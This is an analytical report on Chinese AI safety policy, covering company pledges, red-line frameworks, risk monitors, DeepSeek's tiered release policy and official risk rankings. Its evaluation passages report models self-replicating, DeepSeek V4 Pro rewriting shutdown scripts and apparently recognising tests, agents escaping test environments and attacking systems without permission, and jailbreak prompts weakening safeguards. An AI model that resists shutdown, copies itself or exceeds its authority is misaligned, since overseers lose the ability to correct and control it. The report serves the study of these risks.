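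A general AI law does not seem close. Zhou acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs one now. In April 2026, two articles in state media called such a law "not advisable" and said conditions were "not ripe", because a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. In August, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. That suggests renewed interest, but research is an early stage of lawmaking.

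### Company pledges and red lines

In May 2024 Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

The domestic pledge is broader and less demanding. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed it in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including by red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, which adds a promise to assess the abuse of AI in "frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues think this may refer to catastrophic misuse. As they describe it,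 the pledge has no threshold at which a company must stop.

Outsiders have had little evidence of what the signatories did. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but did not publish the results. In one early count, only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk results. Disclosure has improved since then, at least at DeepSeek.

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI offered companies a more exact method in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. For each danger, the framework sets a "yellow line" that gives early warning and a "red line" that marks unacceptable risk. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protections and oversight before going further. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release. This is more practical than Zhou Bowen's "AI-45° Law" because a developer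 can check each danger separately.

In biology, for example, a model crosses one red line if it lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful agents. The developer predicts a model's abilities before training it, tests them before release and monitors the model afterwards. The tests include WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks. A high score is a warning sign, but it does not show exactly how much the model would help someone without a laboratory or training, so judging whether the model has crossed the line still takes expertise.

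The laboratory has kept adding tests. Its February 2026 study, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, examined agents that change for the worse as they expand their own memory and tools, as well as self-replication when resources are scarce. In an earlier study by the laboratory, more than half of 21 models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication when placed in situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as a sudden rise in workload. The result shows that a model may copy itself without a goal of escaping, but not how often this would happen in normal use.

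CAICT has concentrated on hacking. In November 2025 it published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. Non-experts using ordinary language obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. The models refused fewer than 40 percent of more advanced attempts to bypass their safeguards.

### What Concordia AI's monitoring found

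Concordia AI launched a public risk monitor in late 2025, covering 15 leading developers in China and abroad. It tracks cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, it gives a model a capability score for dangerous knowledge and skills, and a safety score for behaviour such as refusing harmful requests or answering honestly. The risk index combines the two scores, so it rises when a model becomes more capable without becoming safer.

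In the monitor's first report, the highest risk index any model had reached rose over a year by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biology, 31 percent for cyberattacks and 17 percent for chemistry. The increases came mainly because newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, were far more capable than older models but about equally safe.

A record of this kind can never fall, even if later models are safer. The models from DeepSeek and Alibaba had become less risky in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry after an early peak. An increase of 50 percent in the index also does not mean that a catastrophe is 50 percent more likely, because the index measures performance on tests.

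AI Safety in China reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety related to loss of control had stagnated. Chinese rules may have contributed to this difference because they already require companies to teach their models to refuse forbidden requests, and companies can extend that training to questions about pathogens. No rule gives companies a similar reason to work on models' honesty or willingness to be shut down.

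In July 2026 Concordia AI launched a second version of the monitor and reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Models had become more capable, but the new version may also measure risk differently, so the increase is not directly comparable with the 2025 percentages.

### The case for open weights, and the objection

The official argument for open source, the first of Xi's four points in Shanghai, is that open models let developing countries share in AI's benefits. Open models also serve China's own interests. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says they help widen the domestic market for AI chips and carry Chinese technical standards abroad. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* adds that they bring goodwill towards China, attention for start-ups and customers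 for Chinese cloud services. Chip shortages also make it hard for a company to serve many users while training its next model, so it helps if users can run the current one themselves.

Supporters also argue that open models can improve safety because outsiders can inspect them and security teams can adapt them for defensive work. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 after the July intrusion.

The objection, which also appears in Framework 3.0, is that users can remove an open model's safeguards and its developer cannot repair every copy. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that gap persists, a hacking ability that an American company restricts today could be available for anyone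 to download in well under a year. Models from both countries have also escaped test environments in 2026, so copies beyond a developer's reach could increase the risk of loss of control as well as misuse.

Deciding which models are safe to release is also difficult. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that people still lack reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, so an open model that passes a badly designed test could spread around the world. Chinese researchers are working on technical protections. A team at South China University of Technology trained a model to answer harmful requests with irrelevant but harmless text. For example, it might answer a question about making a bomb with instructions for making coffee. If an attacker later retrains the model to be harmful, it becomes worse at following any instructions. This would make misuse harder, but an attacker could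 start from an unprotected model instead.

Chinese policy has begun to reflect these concerns. CNAS cites a Reuters report that, shortly before Xi's speech, the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. The strictest option was to bar public release. The October export proposal was much milder. The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may adopt "tiered governance", with stricter treatment for riskier open models. The *Science* article had also noted that misuse of open models could create "extreme risks" and recommended more caution with frontier models. One of its authors, Wu Shaoqing, worked at DeepSeek.

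### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek's new policy applies tiered governance within a company. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a 12-page summary of the policy, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek will approve online use and the release of weights separately, because the filters on its own servers do not apply to a downloaded model. It will run tests without those filters on every model it plans to release, then place the model in one of three tiers for each danger.

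| Tier | Capability in that area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, protective measures and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | Analysis must show a safety margin below the red line, and the committee must approve |

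Separate tiers are sensible because a model that is mediocre overall could still be unusually good at biology. DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as safety, law and product (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, "DeepSeek publishes an AI risk management policy"). It can invite outside experts but does not have to. Its name resembles that of the committees in the April ethics measures, so DeepSeek may be using a government-required body for a purpose the government did not specify.

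A weakness of the tiers is that they compare models with each other. If another company released an open model that gave real help in making a pathogen, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would then count as L1 in biology, even though it might have been L2 a week earlier. If every company judged its models this way, one careless release would lower the standard for all of them, though DeepSeek could reasonably reply that its own release would add little danger once a stronger model was available. DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and does not promise to publish its full analysis of L3 models. Liu doubts that companies will keep such commitments when they conflict with commercial interests.

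A week before the policy came out, DeepSeek had allowed an unusually detailed assessment of one of its models. It commissioned and paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), but agreed the fee in advance and could not change the findings. Concordia AI compared the model with its predecessor and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI. It found that V4 Pro could help users find and exploit software flaws but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. The model outperformed human baselines on some biology tests and had limited ability to copy or improve itself.

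The safeguards were weaker than these findings might suggest. Prompts designed to get round them lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. DeepSeek's server filters improved resistance to such attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points and helped most in biology, but anyone who downloads a model runs it without them.

In tests, V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of relevant cases without the filters and 12 percent with them. Concordia AI advises caution about these figures because the model often showed signs of recognising this kind of test. The testers also worked only through a programming interface and could not examine the model's internal workings. A second evaluator would make the results more convincing, because Concordia AI helped write the framework from which DeepSeek took its red-line categories.

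Concordia AI found V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities to be below those of the best open and closed models in every area it tested. A model with those results would apparently fall into L1 under DeepSeek's new policy, so the company could release its weights without an ethics committee vote, regardless of what the model did to its shutdown scripts. DeepSeek's own tests might catch that behaviour, and the company recognises that risk depends on how a model tends to behave as well as on what it can do. But the tiers, which determine how closely the company examines a release, rank models only by capability.

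## How much weight do extreme risks get beside content control, ethics and social harms?

DeepSeek's release policy is unusual because it makes CBRN misuse and loss of control central to a decision. Most Chinese authors who list or rank AI's dangers give more prominence to harms that have already happened. Zhu's count of ethics articles also supports this, but it covers only academic journal articles published before ChatGPT. Later evidence covers officials, companies, a state think tank and the media.

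### A coded comparison of Chinese and American documents

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents to find subjects the two countries could usefully discuss. They collected the documents in April 2024, and most dated from 2023 or later. They took government texts from the Digital Policy Alert database and Concordia AI's 2023 report on AI safety in China, then added company white papers and the technical papers that accompany new models. They left out local rules, think-tank reports and international declarations, but made an exception for two draft AI laws by Chinese scholars.

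The researchers read each document line by line in its original language and tagged 430 passages with a risk, a governance approach or both. Seven of their eight risk categories came from AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, and they added the eighth, "dangerous capabilities", themselves. It covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, mass persuasion, autonomy and self-replication, so it contains nearly all the extreme risks. Two of the researchers then judged how far the countries agreed on each risk.

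| Overlap | Risks | Meaning of the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Most or all of the material agrees |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Some agreement, with important differences |
| Weak | Privacy | Most of the evidence shows different understandings or emphases |

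The "moderate" grade for dangerous capabilities combines quite different results. Siddiqui and colleagues found fairly strong agreement on CBRN weapons, although Chinese documents mentioned them less often. They found some concern in China about autonomy, self-replication and escape from human control, but far more in the United States. Chinese documents showed little recognition of persuasion as a dangerous capability, even though Chinese regulators have long worried about algorithms that can mobilise the public.

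Chinese authors also tended to treat weapons knowledge as forbidden content. CAICT's safety benchmark originally listed hazardous chemicals under content security, in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. In its 2023 executive order on AI, the Biden administration asked how much more AI would help someone make a weapon than the internet already did. A model could pass a content test by refusing an obvious question about a nerve agent and still help a chemist who asked a series of innocent-looking questions.

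The grades measure agreement, not importance. Privacy has the weakest overlap of the eight categories, yet it was the most common concern in Zhu's sample. A passing mention and a binding duty also each count as a passage. TC260's February 2024 security requirements, for example, referred to AI's use in making chemical and biological weapons, but Siddiqui and colleagues note that the committee removed the reference from a later draft. Counting mentions in the first version would therefore have overstated how firmly TC260 held the concern.

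The study's eight categories do not include content control or employment, so it cannot directly compare extreme risks with either. Siddiqui and colleagues remark that Chinese evaluations focus more on politically sensitive content, and less on capabilities relevant to national security, than American ones. The two countries' reporting rules support this. Biden's order required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained on biological sequences. China required companies to register services that could mobilise the public. These criteria are better evidence of priorities than mentions of a risk, because they determine which companies must act.

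The two sets of documents also came from different kinds of authors. Party and state bodies supplied only 34 percent of the Chinese passages, while the American government supplied 86 percent of the American ones, according to a calculation from the study's totals. Much of the American material came from Biden's order, which Donald Trump has since rescinded. The researchers used discussion and spot checks to keep their coding consistent but did not calculate how often separate coders agreed. They finished in June 2024, before the Third Plenum and the first AI Safety Governance Framework, so their results are best treated as a baseline that predates most of the official warnings.

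### CAICT's ranking

In November 2025, CAICT published a report that explicitly ranks some risks. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT's researchers set governance priorities by how severe a harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is.

| Priority | Example | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| High | None given | Serious, likely and already present in existing systems |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Fairly low severity, but likely, with mature technology |
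| Medium-low | Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI | Very high severity, but unlikely soon, with immature technology |
| Low | Applications still at the proof-of-concept stage | Little practical effect so far |

CAICT accepted that people might lose control of AGI and that the result would be very severe, but ranked this risk below chatbots leaking data. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

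The simplest way to reconstruct this reasoning is to multiply likelihood, the chance of the event in the next few years, by severity, a score for the harm it would do. The numbers below are invented for illustration and do not come from CAICT.

| Assumption | Data leak | Loss of control | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity cannot exceed 100 | 80% × 10 = 8 | 1% × 100 = 1 | Data leak |
| Severity has no upper limit | 80% × 10 = 8 | 1% × 1,000,000 = 10,000 | Loss of control |
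| Limit of 100, but AGI comes sooner | 80% × 10 = 8 | 20% × 100 = 20 | Loss of control |

In the first row, loss of control has the highest possible severity but scores only an eighth as much as the data leak, because the cap limits severity to ten times that of the leak. Without the cap, loss of control would rank first once its severity passed 800, or 80 times that of the leak. A disaster that killed millions of people would surely be more than 80 times as bad as a chatbot revealing customers' records.

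Removing the cap on severity creates a different problem, because someone can then always imagine a disaster, however far-fetched, that is bad enough to outrank every ordinary harm. A government that followed such a ranking might guard against remote disasters and neglect problems it could fix. CAICT had good reason to want some check on speculation, although capping severity is a crude way to provide it.

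The third row keeps the cap and changes only the timeline. Loss of control ranks above the data leak once the likelihood of losing control passes 8 percent. The ranking therefore depends heavily on forecasts of AI progress, which have often underestimated its speed.

CAICT's third variable, technological maturity, puts extreme risks at a further disadvantage. AGI loss of control is unlikely soon largely because the technology is immature, so scoring maturity separately counts nearly the same thing against it twice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leak's score is multiplied by 0.9 for maturity and loss of control's by 0.2. In the first row, the leak then scores 7.2 and loss of control 0.2, so the leak's score is 36 times as high, up from 8 times.

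Ranking risks by present likelihood can also lead governments to start preparing too late. If reliable methods of control would take ten years to develop and AGI might arrive in eight, the work is already urgent, even though nothing will happen next year. CAICT's call for technical preparation partly addresses this problem, but officials dividing a limited budget may notice the ranking more than the advice.

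CAICT's researchers acknowledged that foreign safety tests put more emphasis on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. A good deal of their own work concerned content. Jeffrey Ding's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (ChinAI, 2026) describes a test of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 by CAICT and the technology company Ant Group. The two organisations found sensitive material in 6 percent of the model's reasoning and called this a new type of content security risk. A separate test found that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200 percent when users tried to induce it.

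CAICT's first benchmark, in April 2024, also tested for more exotic dangers, including an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, in which a model invents facts. Ding first took this to mean that the benchmark was shrinking, but later said he had missed the detailed tests of coding models. CAICT seems to have shifted towards dangers it could measure in existing products.

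By October 2026, CAICT's own tests had found that some frontier models, under particular conditions, attacked real systems without permission. Hu Naying, deputy director of safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, wrote in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026) ("A warning about AI overstepping") that the risk was extending from harmful content to models that exceed their authority. Hu cautioned that recent incidents did not prove that AI was generally out of control or had become self-aware. Some of the tests were run without the safeguards that ordinary users encounter.

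Hu nevertheless wanted independent testing before the release of highly autonomous models, and new tests whenever a model received a major update, more tools or wider permissions. She described the present as a chance to act before the danger spreads. She did not revise the 2025 ranking, but by CAICT's criteria unauthorised action by AI agents should now be a high priority, because it is severe in some settings and already occurs in existing systems. Loss of control of AGI could remain lower on the list, but the two risks are harder to separate because a model that exceeds its authority today may show how a more capable one could escape.

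### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September 2026, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin published an essay in the CAC's journal, *全面筑牢人工智能安全屏障 推动人工智能健康有序发展* ("Build a comprehensive AI security barrier"). Chen's six risks, in order, are:

1. **Political security.** Hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-written material and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict.
2. **Cyber attack and defence.** AI makes it much easier to find software flaws, write malware and attack critical infrastructure.
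3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to gather data, and Chinese users send sensitive information to foreign AI products.
4. **Technological monopoly.** Some countries use export controls, entity lists and closed systems to hold others back.
5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms, bias, misuse of personal data and unclear responsibility outpace the law.
6. **Military conflict.** AI is changing how armies gather intelligence, choose targets and fight.

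Neither loss of control nor CBRN misuse is listed as a separate risk. The second risk comes closest, because an automated attack on power or water systems could cause very large-scale harm, but Chen was mainly concerned about how foreign states and organisations might use such tools. He mentioned agents under the third heading, but as devices that an outsider might take over or that might leak users' data. Under the sixth, he stressed that whoever has the better algorithms will hold the initiative in war. He presented military AI as a contest China must not lose and gave little attention there to accidents.

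Chen used the strongest language for the first risk, calling it a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security" (translated in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) treats the essay as the clearest evidence that China's main debate is about control and speed. In Lee's view, officials want to spread AI through the economy quickly without weakening the Party's control of information and social order. Lee, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, thinks China's frontier-risk community has far less authority than its security and industrial bureaucracies.

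Lee's reading fits the essay, but political security would probably have come first whatever Chen thought about AI, because the Party's national security doctrine makes it the foundation of all other security and protecting it is central to Chen's job. It is more informative that Chen didn't give loss of control a separate heading. Xi had used the term in Shanghai two months earlier, so Chen could have included it without political risk.

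Chen's ministry has also been fairly consistent. In November 2023 it published a list that included data theft, cyberattacks, economic security and military security, according to *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a summary by the American law firm Akin Gump. In an earlier article for the CAC's journal, Chen had warned about cyberattacks, leaks, disinformation and AI-driven "cognitive warfare", as Liu Zhen reported in *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*. The 2026 essay adds new examples of these concerns, but it does not show that the ministry has adopted the scientists' worries about machines that resist control.

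Some of his remedies could still help with extreme risks. China Daily reports that he called for a platform to monitor AI security and give early warnings, and for faster progress on specific AI laws. The platform's operators could detect a loss of control as well as a foreign attack if they looked for agents that copied themselves or entered systems without permission, but they would probably miss a loss of control if they monitored mainly rumours and data leaks.

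State media gave loss of control more prominence than Chen did. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Party journal's website published a commentary by Zhong Yan, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Zhong cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of a complete loss of control and the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that such fears project human behaviour onto machines. Zhong concluded that more and more people saw the danger as real.

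Two weeks after Chen's essay, the state broadcaster CCTV News published a report on the same incident, *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026) ("How can countries hold the line together as AI oversteps?"). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's security studies centre told the broadcaster that people could now investigate real cases of some dangers they had once explored through hypothetical scenarios. Zeng Yi explained that an agent can choose an unacceptable way of solving a problem without wanting to hurt anyone.

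Both pieces were about an American company's failure, and Zhong used it to criticise America's market-led approach to AI. That made loss of control an easy subject for state media that summer. It is less certain that they would give similar attention to an escape by a Chinese model.

### Chinese coverage of four Western essays

A fellow of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, studied a less official audience in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), analysing 61 mainland Chinese media sources. Each source discussed at least one of four essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years.

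| Essay | Main argument | Chinese sources found |
|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" (Leopold Aschenbrenner) | The United States should keep its lead through a huge state project | 13 |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang) | States may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 |
| "AI 2027" (Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues) | A scenario of an American-Chinese race to superintelligence | Over 20 |
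| "The Adolescence of Technology" (Dario Amodei) | The main risks of powerful AI, and defences against them | Over 20 |

The sources included popular technology accounts on WeChat, financial news sites and discussions on Zhihu, a question-and-answer website. Most had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. The study estimates that more than a million people read about each of the last two essays. It classed 85 percent of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay's content. One WeChat account with millions of followers described Amodei as "gentle and elegant", although he had called the Chinese Communist Party a threat.

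Many readers would not have known that competition between the United States and China was a central theme of all four essays, because only 43 percent of the sources mentioned it. The share was 60 percent for "AI 2027" and 18 percent for Amodei's essay. One financial site translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). A headhunting company replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". The study attributes these changes mostly to the choices of individual writers and editors, because the original essays were freely available in China.

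These editors removed the political content but kept the discussion of catastrophe, so content control limited how Chinese readers learned about extreme risks without keeping the subject from them. An author can evidently discuss human extinction in a popular Chinese outlet more easily than the Party's possible misuse of AI.

The study cannot show how much attention extreme risks receive compared with other subjects, because it included only sources about these essays. A sample of all Chinese reporting on AI might contain far more about jobs, new products or fraud. A million readers is a small audience in a country where, by Chen's figure, more than 500 million people had used AI products by June 2026. A neutral summary also does not mean that its author agrees with the essay or that readers were persuaded.

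State outlets had a small part in this coverage. The Paper, a state media outlet, covered two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third. The study inferred that there was no coherent official line on transformative AI. That looked less true after Amodei called in September for a slowdown and tighter export controls. Lee reports that Chinese state media called this a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's warnings about AI were much the same as before, but they now came with a demand that would affect China.

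### Why the lists differ

Officials and think tanks give most space to dangers they already have to manage. They usually treat loss of control as a serious future problem, although the incidents of 2026 have begun to make it a more immediate concern. The sources differ on which extreme risks they include.

In the coded comparison, China and the United States were closer on CBRN misuse than on loss of control. CAICT's 2025 report, however, discussed loss of control but not CBRN misuse. AI Safety in China called this surprising because CAICT's president had spoken publicly about the importance of CBRN risks. Three days after the CAICT report, the State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control that described the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals as increasingly prominent. Its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues did not mention dangers from AI.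 The government may have singled out chemicals because China had recently helped host an international workshop on AI and chemical safety.

Experts who write for an international audience tend to list more risks. That same month, a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published a report led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. It covered cyberattacks, CBRN and missile misuse, loss of control and threats to human survival. It proposed international procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and halting a model's deployment. Yet the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety.

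The same gap appeared within the CAC's publications in September 2026. Its journal printed Chen's essay, which has no separate heading for any extreme risk, one day before TC260 released a framework that lists both weapons misuse and escape from human control. The CAC oversees both the journal and the committee, but Chen wrote as head of the intelligence service, while TC260 drew on companies and research institutes. Anyone who inferred "China's" priorities from one text alone would have badly misjudged those in the other.

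## Do the statements show real concern, or diplomacy and political control?

On 14 September 2026, the day TC260 released a framework warning that AI progress might outrun human control, China's foreign ministry answered an American call for slower AI development by complaining of "fearmongering". Foreign analysts explain such contrasts in three main ways. Some think Chinese officials increasingly fear the same disasters as Western researchers. Others think official talk of AI *anquan* is mainly about the Party's control, and others still that Beijing wants status and information from its dealings with other countries. The record supports part of each view. Officials' concern about extreme risks appears to be real and growing, but they have rarely given up much because of it.

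### The case for growing concern

In *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024), an interview conducted soon after the Third Plenum, Sheehan said the top leadership now saw AI regulation as a matter of national power, rather than mainly as a way to manage public opinion. He noticed that official explainers of the plenum's resolution discussed AI *anquan* in terms previously used for large industrial accidents. He concluded that Chinese and Western scientists, who had long used "safety" to mean different things, might now sometimes mean the same thing. When Colville asked what the leaders understood about AI, Sheehan answered that "we don't really know".

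The concern could be real even if China's leaders think about AI differently from people in Silicon Valley. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), a collection of interviews, Sheehan says Americans fit every incident into a story about whether AGI is close. He says China's leaders see AI more as a tool for many industries and judge new evidence without fitting it into that story. If he is right, their concern should grow when systems misbehave, as it seems to have after the incidents of summer 2026.

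Sheehan asked small groups of influential Chinese AI policy figures to rank seven risks by how much they worried about each over the next decade. Employment ranked sixth in early 2024 and far higher in early 2026. These surveys show that people close to policy can change their views quickly, but more worry about jobs is not evidence of more worry about catastrophe.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supports its case with quotations in a memo listing 13 items, including Xi's July speech, his 2024 agreement with Joe Biden to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, and Premier Li Qiang's 2025 call for a global governance framework. All are relevant, and together they make it hard to argue that Chinese officials never discuss these dangers.

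But MIRI chose statements "demonstrating their desire to coordinate", so the memo cannot show how typical those statements are. If officials and prominent experts made 1,000 public statements about AI in a year, a compiler could produce the same 13-item memo whether 20 or 400 of them were encouraging (these numbers are invented). When MIRI updated the memo a month after the "fearmongering" reply, it added the new framework's warning but left out the reply. Four of the 13 items feature Zeng Yi, who was already one of China's most outspoken scientists on extinction. Someone else could compile an equally accurate memo of hostile statements, starting with the "fearmongering" reply and Chen Yixin's essay.

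### The case that *anquan* means Party control

Colville wrote the sharpest reply to Sheehan, which China Media Project published in July 2025. Colville also criticised Sheehan's colleague Scott Singer and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Singer had found a "surprising consensus" with Western companies in the safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Colville pointed out that ten of those companies had also contributed to the CAC's standards, which list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values".

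The standards require companies to keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month. A body that helped draft the standards also helped write a set of sample questions, which present advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and public artwork as a possible form of terrorism. Colville asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Z.ai and DeepSeek named none and praised government policy, while Alibaba's named some but added government-sponsored initiatives. He concluded that political security comes first whenever Chinese companies promise "safety".

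Colville gives strong evidence of what the CAC makes companies do, but this evidence cannot show that the companies or their regulators are unconcerned about anything else. A developer can censor answers about Taiwan and also test whether its model resists shutdown, as DeepSeek now does. Two scientists who worked on the standards had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan.

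Colville also counts authoritarian governments' use of AI to shape public opinion as a catastrophic risk. That could do grave harm, but it is a different danger from mass death or machines that nobody can stop. The Party could use AI to shape opinion while sincerely trying to prevent those other dangers.

Lee associates control with the Ministry of State Security and the CAC, and speed with the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning body. The latter two carry out the "AI+" programme, which aims to raise the adoption of AI agents and new smart devices above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. No institution of similar rank advocates mainly for frontier safety, and Lee finds little support for restraint in the army's public doctrine.

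Lee also argues that a Chinese company has more immediate reason to fear breaking rules on politically sensitive content than developing a dangerous capability, because a violation could threaten its future business. Lee asks whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control". An AI system that always obeyed the Party would fit Xi's wording even if it left everyone else with little control.

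### The case for status, information and a seat at the table

Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* quotes Melanie Hart, a former State Department official now at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. She says Beijing used AI safety talks with the Biden administration primarily "to gather information about the United States" and often sent foreign ministry staff who lacked technical expertise. She would take China more seriously if it sent technical experts.

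Her explanation is plausible but not the only one. Diplomats without technical training can learn about American policy but are poorly suited to collecting technical secrets. A government that was worried but unsure what to think would also want information, and people involved in TC260's second framework said in September 2025 that they were unsure.

Other sceptics doubt China's commitments more than its concern about AI risk. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, says China's willingness to make and keep robust international commitments on AI safety is "low". Yet he says a terrorist who made a biological weapon with AI could endanger both China and the United States, and that reducing such risks will eventually require cooperation.

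Beijing's interest in status is easier to document. Lim (2026) argues in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants to take part as an equal when countries set AI standards. Sheehan told Colville that the organisers of the 2024 World AI Conference clearly wanted foreigners to see China as open, responsible and ahead in some areas.

In November 2026, Qing Yuan warned in *Qiushi* that AI might threaten human survival, and used the warning to argue that no country could manage such risks alone. Qing Yuan also attacked unnamed countries for imposing export controls and forming small clubs outside the United Nations, and praised the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai that year, as a major Chinese initiative. The essay thus presents the possibility of extinction as a reason to accept institutions in which China has more influence. This argument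 serves Beijing's interests, but a danger that crosses borders would require international institutions anyway.

### Comparing the predictions with the record

An official could make the same speech out of fear of AI, to defend the Party or to impress foreigners, so quotations alone cannot establish the motive. The government's actions are better evidence because they would differ more depending on the motive.

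| | Growing concern | Party control | Status and information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic rules | Tests for extreme risks become binding, perhaps after a delay | Content rules stay the strictest | Frameworks impress foreigners but bind few companies |
| Spending | Public money for frontier-safety research grows | Money goes to filtering and monitoring | Money goes to conferences and diplomacy |
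| Institutions | Technical bodies gain power to stop a model | The CAC and State Security keep the power | New bodies deal mainly with foreigners |
| When safety is costly | Officials hold back a valuable model | Officials accept costs for political stability | Officials accept limits only if rivals do too |

Party control best explains China's binding domestic rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China can refuse to register a chatbot over its political answers, but no binding rule requires developers to test whether a model resists shutdown. Recent policy gives more support to the view that concern is growing. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment observes in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that regulators shifted their attention in 2026 from the content AI produces to the actions it takes.

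Proposals for stricter rules are also appearing in prominent places. Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, wrote in the *People's Daily* on 1 December that high-risk systems should undergo special monitoring, leave records for auditors and have people ready to take over. The article, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speed up the building of a safe and controllable AI development system"), also calls for stronger testing and legal controls on market entry. It lists loss of control alongside the malicious use of AI, just after data abuse and deepfakes. Zhang has no power to enact any of this, so the article shows what the Party's main newspaper is willing to print.

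There is little evidence on safety spending. Chinese researchers publish far more on frontier safety than they did in 2024, but nobody has published a total for government funding, and independent researchers have very little funding. Support for industry is better documented. The News International reports that the latest Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI a main strategy for development, and that local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent.

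A company could, however, spend little on safety and still sincerely fear losing control of its models, if it expected to use its competitors' research. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, interviewed by Thompson, says Chinese laboratories think they can "piggyback" on American work on alignment and security. Relying on that work would be risky if American methods came too late or did not suit Chinese models.

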